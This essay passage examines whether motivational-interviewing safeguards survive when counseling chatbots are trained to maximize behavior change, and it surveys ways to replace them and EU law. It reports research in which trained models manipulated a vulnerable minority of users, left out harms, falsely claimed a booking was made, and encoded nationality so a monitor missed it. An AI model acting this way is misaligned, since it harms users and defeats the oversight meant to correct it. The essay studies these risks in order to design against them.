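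None of this was MI. The researchers instructed the AI to supply information, including concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. In the policy experiments it wrote nearly 300 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A coder using the MITI would probably have marked much of this as persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. That suggests it was more persuasive because it said more, whereas an MI practitioner tries to get the client to do most of the talking.

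The experiments provide little evidence about gentler methods. The human persuaders reported that most of their conversations relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders weren't necessarily trained in MI, and someone with a view on government policy isn't in the same position as an ambivalent drinker. An AI system could still be much better, or much worse, at drawing out a person's own reasons than at supplying new ones.

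The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. Such fading would be a serious weakness in a treatment for drinking, because the drinker has to keep to his decision for months, but it would matter much less to a jeweler, who needs the customer to stay persuaded only until the sale.

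## Would the safeguards survive in a system trained to maximize behavior change?

MIBot's developers told it how to counsel smokers in a long written prompt. A company with enough users could instead train its chatbot on results, using reinforcement learning. The chatbot holds many conversations and receives a score, called the reward, for each. Training then makes the kinds of reply that came before high scores more likely. Suppose a company trains an app for heavy drinkers this way, and the chatbot receives a point whenever a user reports, a month after a conversation, that he is drinking less.

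Many users might be grateful for such an app. But Miller and Rollnick wrote their safeguards for a person, who can notice a conflict of interest, feel uneasy about it and stop. Training an app to maximize behavior change could weaken each safeguard, some more than others.

### Is reward a stake?

Reward fits the literal 2002 definition of a stake, a gain or loss that depends on the client's choice. The chatbot gets a point if the man with the quiet evenings cuts down and nothing if he carries on, as a salesperson earns a commission only if the customer buys.

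An obvious objection is that reward is a stake only in a figurative sense. A commission benefits a salesperson, but most people would say that software has no interests for a point to serve. The reward may also no longer exist by the time real people use the system, because a developer can finish training and stop the scoring before releasing it.

But Miller and Rollnick worry about a counselor's stakes because they can bias her opinion, and reward can bias a system that has no interests. If replies that ignored the man's need for rest scored higher, training would make them more common, however much he needed it. If the app then favored cutting down, he could learn little from that, because it would favor cutting down for nearly everyone. Ending the scoring wouldn't remove the bias, because training would already have shaped how the app replies.

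The best counterexample is the community nurse. Miller and Rollnick allow her to use MI because her stake in the outcome matches her patient's interests. A developer could say the same of an app for smokers. Nearly every smoker would be healthier if they quit, so a bias toward quitting should rarely hurt anyone.

That is a good argument about smoking but a weaker one about drinking, because a man who has drunk heavily every day for years can become dangerously ill if he stops suddenly, and the app would be rewarded for that change too. The nurse also had evidence that the medication suited her own patient. The app's reward is the same for every user who changes, so it doesn't show that anyone has checked whether the change suits a particular user. Reward is therefore a stake in the sense that matters for the safeguards, though it may be fairly harmless in some uses.

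### The company's stake

The company has its own stake, whatever it rewards the chatbot for. It might charge a health insurer for each user who cuts down, or need good results to show investors. This stake fits the 2002 definition whether or not software can have a stake, because the company's owners gain or lose money.

Either stake can exist without the other. A charity with nothing to gain might reward its chatbot for behavior change because that seemed the natural measure of success, and the chatbot would still be biased. A private clinic might take a chatbot that nobody had rewarded for changing anyone and instruct it to fill beds. Kong and Moon tested something like the clinic's case with their requests for help selling diamonds, so we can infer little about the charity's case from their results.

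Where both stakes are present, the company also has less reason to examine how its chatbot gets results. If a court or an employer required people to use the app and saw what they reported, users would be subject to that institution's power as well as to a stake in the outcome. Miller and Rollnick rule out MI altogether when the two are combined.

### One hundred clients

Even if Miller and Rollnick are right that MI can't move people against their values, their claim covers only MI, and a chatbot rewarded for behavior change doesn't have to keep using MI. It may start out that way, but if flattery or one-sided facts produced more change in some users, training would favor those tactics instead.

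Suppose 100 clients talk to a chatbot about making a change that would serve the values of 60 of them but not the other 40. The developer is choosing between two policies for selecting the chatbot's replies. Under policy A, the chatbot explores a client's reasons against changing and backs off if they seem serious. Under policy B, it is better at keeping those reasons out of the conversation.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
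|---|---|---|
| Clients who change, of the 60 whose values favor it | 45 | 50 |
| Clients who change, of the 40 whose values don't | 4 | 24 |
| Score if every change counts as a gain | 49 | 74 |
| Score if unwanted changes count as losses | 41 | 26 |

A system rewarded for behavior change would score 74 under policy B and 49 under policy A. But B helps only 5 more of the people who should change, and it changes the behavior of 20 more people who shouldn't. About a third of the changes counted as successes under B went against the person's own values, compared with one in 12 under A. If unwanted changes count as losses, A scores higher, 41 to 26.

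An unwanted change may not always be as bad as a wanted one is good. If 60 people gain years of life and 40 give up a pleasure they could easily replace, the developer might reasonably accept more unwanted changes. A is still better as long as an unwanted change counts for more than a quarter as much as a wanted one.

The developer can calculate the score that favors B by messaging each client a month later. To calculate the other score, he has to know what each client valued before the conversation, which he can't reliably find out afterward.

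These numbers are invented, and Miller and Rollnick would presumably expect a zero where the table has 24, because they believe no way of talking can move people against their values. If they are right, a reward for change would select the most helpful policy. But training would be a hard test of that belief, because it searches for any way of talking that produces more change.

### Restraint and unease

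Human practitioners sometimes decline to steer someone, as Rollnick did when the injured woman's attorney asked for his help. A chatbot trained on results receives no reward for declining to steer a user unless the user changes anyway, so the training would tend to make it decline less often. The developer might hope that the effects of earlier safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, would persist.

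Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a similar case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The model is long out of date, and the researchers rewarded approval rather than behavior change, but one of their settings was therapy.

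In that setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings to replies that supported it. The model gave sound advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft.

Real clients would not all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made most of the users sensible and left a small minority gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2 percent, the model learned to recognize them from background information. It gave harmful advice only to them and replied appropriately to everyone else. At that rate, a supervisor who reviewed 34 randomly chosen sessions would have an even chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

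Another of their settings is closer to MI because the users were ambivalent about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. But without being instructed to, the model influenced undecided people by omitting reasons, which is what Black and Forsberg fear a practitioner may do.

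More safety training did little to help in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The researchers also had a second model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. That often reduced the harm, but it backfired when the chatbot was supposed to book travel and the booking tool failed. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, whereas without the filter it learned to claim that it had made the booking.

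Miller and Rollnick also rely on the practitioner's unease as a safeguard. A language model, whether or not it feels anything, can write out misgivings before it replies, and these might serve the same purpose. Williams and colleagues let trained models reason where users couldn't see it. The reasoning almost never led a model away from the harmful reply, and the models usually justified that reply as good for the user. An intake worker who earns a bonus for admissions may reason in much the same way when she concludes that every caller needs to be admitted.

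*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found a similar pattern in a model trained toward one kind of choice and then given written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly explained away the violations in its reasoning. If the same holds for counseling, a company couldn't rely on pasting Miller and Rollnick's guidelines into the prompt after training.

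These experiments used small models and simulated people. Williams and colleagues found the same problem in models up to about three times as large, but they didn't test real users, which would have been hard to justify ethically. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extended the question to models that compete for an audience, as rival coaching apps might. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real people in the United States, Britain and India, on health, finance and public policy. The researchers separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behavior changed. A reward based only on behavior change would give a chatbot the same score for changing a client's behavior by helping him think as for changing it by tricking him.

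### Resistance as a warning

An MI practitioner is supposed to try something different when a client argues back. When Niklas, the retired factory worker in the Danish study, objected to his therapist's interpretation, she could have concluded either that she had put it badly or that she was pursuing a change he didn't want.

If clients who resist are less likely to change, rewarding a chatbot for behavior change also trains it to reduce resistance. Dropping a mistaken goal would reduce resistance but forfeit the reward, so training would favor pursuing the same goal in ways that provoke less resistance. Clients might then object less often even though they had just as much reason to object.

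Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, trained three small language models to respond better when a client defends the way things are. A counselor can go wrong at such moments by arguing with the client, or by dropping the subject of change to keep him comfortable. The researchers took 452 of these moments from MI transcripts and trained the models on pairs of replies, one good and one showing one of these mistakes, so that good replies became more likely.

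Training against arguing made all three models worse at keeping to the subject of change. An automatic judge rated the trained models better at this than the originals in only about 40 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would have meant no difference. Two of the three became more respectful of the client's position. Training against giving in had almost no effect, because the models already rarely gave in.

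In one exchange, a client says he has five or six beers but spreads them over the evening. The original model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about it. The trained model tells him he has a good point and that how he drinks matters more than the total. He would probably resist the trained model's reply less, but it is worse health advice.

The study suggests that training can make a conversation more comfortable without making it better for the client. It isn't evidence that a chatbot would push past a client's objections, because these models came to steer less. The details are uncertain because three trained human coders agreed poorly about which replies kept to the subject. Chen and colleagues note that persistence is legitimate in MI because the client chose the goal, and they don't assume their findings apply where a system imposes the goal.

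Training with simulated clients creates a different problem. According to *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026), current simulated clients reveal too much too easily, accept a therapist's interpretations without resistance, and resolve their main problems in one session. A chatbot that practiced on them would rarely meet anyone like Niklas, so it would have little chance to learn what his objection meant. Sabour and colleagues have built simulated clients with more realistic histories and reactions, which may help.

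### Telling clients they are free to choose

MI practitioners regularly remind clients that the decision is theirs. This safeguard seems the most likely to survive training, because the reminder may make people more likely to agree.

In the "but you are free" technique, someone makes a request and adds that the other person is free to refuse. Christopher Carpenter, a communication researcher, published a meta-analysis of the technique in 2013. VICE's *get what you want from people* reports that the meta-analysis covered 42 studies and 22,000 people, and *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* reports that the added words doubled the chances of agreement.

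Later evidence is less impressive. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias, and together those seven showed no reliable effect (0.11, with a margin of error that included zero). Fillon and colleagues also estimated that few of the published findings would replicate. A typical request in this research is for spare change for the bus, which is a much smaller request than asking someone to give up drinking.

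If telling clients that the choice is theirs makes them more likely to change, a chatbot rewarded for change would learn to say it, perhaps just before asking for a commitment. If it has no effect, that reward gives the chatbot no reason to keep saying it. A reward for fidelity to MI might, because the MITI code credits such statements. Either way, whether the chatbot kept making these statements would not depend on whether the client really was free to choose.

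When a practitioner tells the drinker that the choice is his, she is making a kind of promise, and he can test it by saying he'll keep drinking for now. If she accepts that and moves on, she meant it. The app might also tell him on Monday that the choice is his, and then remind him about his drinking every morning until Friday.

### Change talk as a ready-made reward

The company has to wait a month to learn whether a user is drinking less, and many users won't answer. Miller and Rollnick describe the same difficulty for practitioners in the 2002 edition of *Motivational Interviewing*. They call behavior change the ultimate criterion, but say that clinicians seldom get reliable information about it, and that this information comes too late and isn't specific enough to improve their practice. They therefore advise learners to guide themselves by what the client says from minute to minute,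 trying to increase change talk and reduce resistance. They add that this feedback is always available at no extra cost.

A developer could use this almost directly as a proxy reward, an easily measured stand-in for the result he wants. A program can count the change talk in a transcript within seconds, and the textbook appears to recommend doing so.

The amount of change talk would be a poor proxy for behavior change, because it hardly predicts behavior, and training could increase the talk without helping anyone. A chatbot might ask a drinker why he rated the importance of changing at five and not three, then ask the same about his confidence, his health and his savings. He would give a reason each time, and the amount of change talk would keep rising even after a practitioner would have noticed that he was saying whatever would end the conversation.

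A count of change talk also doesn't distinguish a client who politely agrees with a chatbot from one who has worked something out for himself. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) compares three MI chatbots with professional counselors. The counselors' clients voiced change talk more than 20 times per session, and it seemed to come mostly from their own reflection. Two of the chatbots tended to lead with advice, which the researchers think may have held change talk back. They could see this only because they recorded how much of the change talk followed advice.

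No published system appears to use change talk as its training reward. *CAMI* (2025) evaluates an MI chatbot partly by how well it evokes change talk, but the chatbot relies on prompts, with no further training. A developer could fairly easily turn that measure into a reward.

### What developers reward now

Some developers reward good practice instead of results. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write the thoughts a counselor might have before replying, which a larger model then uses to write the reply. They used a language model to infer the thinking that could have produced counselors' replies in 110 good MI sessions. They rewarded the small model when its assessment of the client and choice of strategy resembled this inferred thinking, and when its reasoning was coherent. It earned nothing extra if the client changed, so this reward doesn't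 give the model a stake in the client's choice. But the reward could still pass on any slant in those sessions.

*TherapyGym* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot trained on scores for safety and for skill in cognitive behavior therapy. The average skill score given by human raters rose from 0.15 to 0.57, while the safety violations they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20. A therapist can be skilled in cognitive behavior therapy, as in MI, and still pursue the wrong goal, but this reward at least doesn't favor one client choice over another.

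Other rewards depend more on how the client responds. *DeepSAGE* (2026), a system for cognitive behavior therapy, rewards a chatbot partly for how much the client discloses about himself and partly for moving through the stages of a session. The training method in *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) rewards improvements in a simulated client's emotional state. It also rewards moving the counseling forward, and the reward is larger when the client feels good. A practitioner might sensibly wait until a client feels better before suggesting the next step, but she could also learn to ask for agreement when he is least inclined to refuse.

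The closest case to the drinking app is a virtual coach called Sam. In *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2023) collected data from 671 daily smokers over up to five sessions. Sam gave them exercises to prepare for quitting, such as imagining the person they wanted to become. It used compliments and expressions of empathy from MI, but also more direct persuasion, including appeals to expert recommendations. At the next session, smokers rated the effort they had put into the exercise from zero to ten. The further the rating was above the average, the higher Sam's reward.

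Albers and colleagues accepted only people who were already thinking about quitting or preparing to, which in the invented example means recruiting from the 60 and leaving out the 40. Smokers who didn't want to quit were protected by the researchers' choice of participants, and the same reward would not have protected them if they had been included.

The coach's algorithm also gave weight to effort in later sessions, so it could gain by moving people into a state where the next attempt at persuasion would be more likely to work. It defined that state by whether the smoker wanted to do the exercise, felt he needed to, and had something to remind him. Albers and colleagues ran a simulation in which the coach always chose the best strategy. After 20 attempts, about 63 percent of the simulated people were above average on all three measures, compared with one in eight at the start. They didn't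 test this on real smokers.

A coach that strengthens someone's wish to do the exercises gives him the help he wanted if he signed up hoping to quit. But the same algorithm could strengthen any wish that made a person easier to persuade next time. Miller and Rollnick had a similar worry about MI, because it also changes what people want. If a company asked Sam's users whether they wanted to do their exercises, it would be relying on answers that training could reward the algorithm for changing.

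## What could take the place of a practitioner's restraint in such a system?

A human practitioner can notice that a change would be bad for her client and stop steering. The developer of the drinking app would have to build a substitute for that restraint. He could change what training rewards, limit how far ahead it optimizes, let someone outside the company decide when the app may steer, or let the user decide. Governments can also ban some kinds of steering, as the European Union has. Researchers have tested versions of the first two options, though not in counseling. Letting an outsider decide and giving users the fuller kind of control are only proposals.

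### Rewarding what clients endorse later

The company could ask each user after a month whether he is glad of what he decided, rather than whether he is drinking less, and reward the chatbot only if he is glad. A user who cut down and regretted it would then count against the app, as would one who carried on drinking and wished he hadn't. In principle the reward would no longer favor either choice, which removes much of what made it a stake in the user's decision.

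*RLHS* (2025) tests a related method, in which raters judge a chatbot's reply after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Raters usually judge replies immediately, when bad advice may still sound good. Models trained on immediate ratings left users more satisfied at the time, but models trained on hindsight ratings did better on later ratings and on a measure of how much users benefited.

Hindsight helps when a person finds out something he didn't know, such as that a product he bought doesn't work. It is less reliable when the conversation has changed what he wants, because he then judges the result by a standard that the chatbot helped to set. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out this problem mathematically. They give a person a different reward function R for each state of mind θ, and let the AI system's actions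 move him from one state to another. A designer can then add up the value of the system's actions a, in situations s, from different points of view:

- **As he saw things at the start:** Σ R<sub>θ(start)</sub>(s, a)
- **As he sees things at the end:** Σ R<sub>θ(end)</sub>(s, a)

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would initially rate this at –100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. If only his final view counts, the system scores best by converting him, even if it can act only once. They call this "carte blanche" for influence.

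The same thing could happen with the 100 clients in the earlier example, where policy A explores serious reasons against changing and policy B keeps them out of the conversation. Suppose the company adds a point for everyone who changes and is later glad, and subtracts one for everyone who changes and regrets it. If everyone whose values opposed the change regrets making it, A scores 41 and B scores 26. But B moved 24 people against their values, and if its steering also makes just 8 of them glad they changed, B scores 42 and training favors B again.

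Some of those eight may be right to be glad. A man who comes to love his sober evenings has also changed his standard. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit influence most people would welcome or influence they would find appalling, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

If the result were judged by what the client valued beforehand, the chatbot would gain nothing by winning him over, but it could also reinforce unhealthy thinking. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man named Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them himself. People often go to counseling hoping to see things differently, so holding the chatbot to their initial preferences would be a poor way to protect them.

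The company could reward good decisions instead of particular results. Independent raters would read each transcript and check whether the client had the relevant facts and had considered his strongest reasons on both sides. A well-considered decision to keep drinking would score as highly as one to stop. This approach addresses Black and Forsberg's worry about crowding out good reasons more directly than a question about regret does.

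Raters can only judge what is in the transcript, though, so they would miss any reason the chatbot never drew out. An interviewer could record the client's main reasons before the conversation for raters to look for. But the chatbot might then learn to mention his need for rest, get a "yes, I know," and return to talking about his daughter. The raters would have to judge whether he had really thought about rest, which is much harder than checking whether it was mentioned.

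### Training one step at a time

Myopic training rewards a system only for immediate results. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reply credit for rewards that arrive much later, so it can favor a friendly chat on Monday because the chat makes a user easier to persuade on Friday. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that removes this incentive without making the system useless for long tasks.

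Under MONA, each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The system can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can foresee their value.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial tasks. In one, a language model summarized loan applications and then decided on each loan from its summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the decision that training would reward, but a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote favorably about a Welsh teacher's finances and more doubtfully about those of an English teacher whose application was otherwise identical. The model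 trained with MONA avoided the monitor's penalty without using nationality at all.

A counseling chatbot could slant its summaries of what a client says in much the same way, and a program that looked for pushy language would miss it. MONA would also remove the incentive Sam, the smoking coach, had for making people easier to persuade next time. If the immediate reward didn't depend on the client's choice either, the chatbot would no longer have a stake in that choice, but the overseer might. If she works for the company and approves whatever she thinks will get people to drink less, the chatbot will learn to steer clients as she would.

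Change talk is a more immediate problem, because clients voice it within the session. If the developer counts change talk in the client's next reply as part of the immediate reward, myopic training will encourage a question about the man's daughter. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix misbehavior that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattery. They suggest a turn of dialogue as one natural step. A developer who treated a whole session as one step would leave even more room for steering within it.

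A short horizon can also hide harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins a click now and loses the reader's trust later. A chatbot trained to get a commitment today might similarly discourage a client from coming back. The overseer is supposed to prevent this by looking ahead, and she must also recognize slow benefits. Suppose the chatbot spends half an hour discussing why the drinker is so tired, and this helps him find another way to rest several weeks later. Training will encourage that half hour only if she saw its value at the time. An experienced counselor might well see it, but one who had learned to judge sessions by the amount of change talk probably wouldn't.

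Showing the overseer which users had cut down would undo MONA, though the company would be tempted to do it to improve her judgment. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals about nationality came back. They criticize the hindsight ratings in *RLHS* for the same reason. Their objection seems especially strong in counseling, where steering can change the client's later view, so foresight from people who know the work looks safer. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct most misbehavior. Using MONA also means losing good strategies that no overseer understands.

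### Letting someone else decide when to steer

In their 2002 chart, Miller and Rollnick decide whether MI is appropriate by asking about the practitioner's opinion, stake and power. A company could have an outside reviewer answer similar questions before a conversation begins:

1. Does someone with no stake have good evidence that this change would benefit this user?
2. Who gains if he changes, and would they gain even if the change were bad for him?
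3. Can anyone who learns what he decides punish him for it?

The app would evoke change talk only with the reviewer's permission. Otherwise it would give equal attention to the reasons for and against change, as in a decisional balance. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement, but it follows the developers' safeguards more closely than a new reward does, because it can prohibit steering even when steering would be effective.

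The decision whether to steer a client has to be made outside the trained model to be of much use. The Chain-of-Ethic prompt leaves that decision to the model, which may have learned in training to explain ethical principles away, as Howe and Carroll's model did. Neutral conversations should also use a separate model not trained to change behavior. Otherwise, if a reviewer forbids steering, the app might keep doing it less openly.

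The first question is the hardest for the reviewer. She could approve an app for smokers fairly easily. For the drinker, she would need to know whether he might have dangerous withdrawal symptoms and what else in his life gives him any rest. Some of this will come out only once he starts talking, so she would need to be able to withdraw permission partway through. She would also depend on the company to answer the second question, and if it pays her, she has a financial interest of her own.

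Carroll and colleagues analyze a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person, before and after any influence, would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. In several of their examples, only doing nothing passes the test. A reviewer who demanded that much certainty would seldom let the app steer anyone. This could harm a drinker with liver disease, since a balanced conversation might weaken his resolve to stop. That risk seems acceptable in a reviewer's default, but not for a patient whose doctor has already advised him to stop.

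### Telling users and letting them refuse

Before its first conversation with the drinker, the app could display a notice:

"This program is designed to help people drink less. Your health insurer pays us if you do. The program will ask more about your reasons for cutting down than your reasons for carrying on. You can choose another goal, ask it to treat both sides equally, or turn it off."

This answers the complaint that clients never asked for change, and part of the complaint that they don't notice the steering. It also comes before any steering, so the app can't use MI to obtain consent to MI. Company staff should write the notice themselves, because a chatbot trained on results could learn to use whichever wording loses the fewest users. Turning the program off should also stop the daily reminders, whatever the chatbot has learned.

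Software could also offer a kind of disclosure that a human practitioner would find very hard to provide. After each conversation, the app could list what the client had said for and against drinking less, and mark which of those remarks it had followed up. A client might see that it had asked four questions about his daughter and none about his evenings. Many clients would never look at the list, but a journalist or regulator could.

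The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI system. The notice above discloses much more, since it also covers the goal and the money. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) say that such labels reduce the risk of deception, but acknowledge that deceptive techniques can sometimes distort people's behavior despite them. Nobody appears to have tested how a fuller notice would affect users of an MI chatbot.

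A user may also give conflicting instructions at different times. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order fast food. The drinker might likewise tell the app on Sunday to keep pressing him about his drinking, then tell it on Tuesday evening to leave him alone. MI's respect for autonomy suggests that the app should stop on Tuesday, and perhaps ask him the next morning which instruction he wants to keep.

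Disclosure helps people least when they can't refuse. A man whose probation officer requires him to use the app gains little from an off switch. Under Miller and Rollnick's 2002 rule, a company whose interests conflict with the user's shouldn't use MI on him, even if he has read the notice and agreed.

### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. According to the European Commission, a system falls under the ban only if it meets four conditions:

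1. Someone places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behavior materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair his ability to make an informed decision and lead him to one he would not otherwise have made.
4. His behavior causes significant harm to him or others, or is reasonably likely to.

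Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission reads the law.

On that reading, the ban covers manipulation that nobody intended. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because those techniques earn better feedback in training, so the drinking app's developer couldn't excuse himself by saying he had only rewarded results. The guidelines also allow authorities to consider the effect on particular individuals when a system tailors its manipulation. That matters if a chatbot misleads only a few susceptible users, as the one in Williams and colleagues' experiments did.

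Ordinary MI would probably fall outside the ban. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it. A chatbot that steered clients without telling them would not fit that description well. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to some content so that a person doesn't notice other content, which is close to following up one remark and passing over another. Still, an authority would have to show that this had seriously impaired the client's decision, and MI clients usually know what they are deciding.

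Under the guidelines, the ban also doesn't affect lawful medical treatment that meets certain conditions. For example, subliminal techniques may be acceptable in treating a mental disease if the treatment meets medical standards and the patient or their legal representative explicitly consents. A coaching app that isn't medical treatment couldn't rely on this exemption.

The law differs most sharply from Miller and Rollnick's safeguards in requiring significant harm. The European Commission concludes that a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking is unlikely to cause such harm, because the long-term benefits of quitting outweigh any discomfort. By contrast, a well-being chatbot that exploited users' vulnerabilities to get them to exercise dangerously hard could fall under the ban, even if its provider had meant only to keep them healthy. The same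 might be true of an app that pushed a dependent drinker to stop overnight.

The law would probably not cover a jeweler's chatbot that talked a customer into a larger ring, unless the purchase did him serious financial harm. It responds more to danger than to the seller's interest in the sale, as did the language models that would help to sell diamonds but not tobacco. EU consumer law may fill some of this gap, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that even accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a distorting way.

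It is still unclear how far any of this will restrain companies. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, says that the rules for enforcing the ban would apply only from August 2, 2026. Most of the member states the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, but they had very little experience of applying it. Like the company's own raters, an authority investigating the drinking app would face the difficulty of working out what the man would have decided if the conversation had gone differently.
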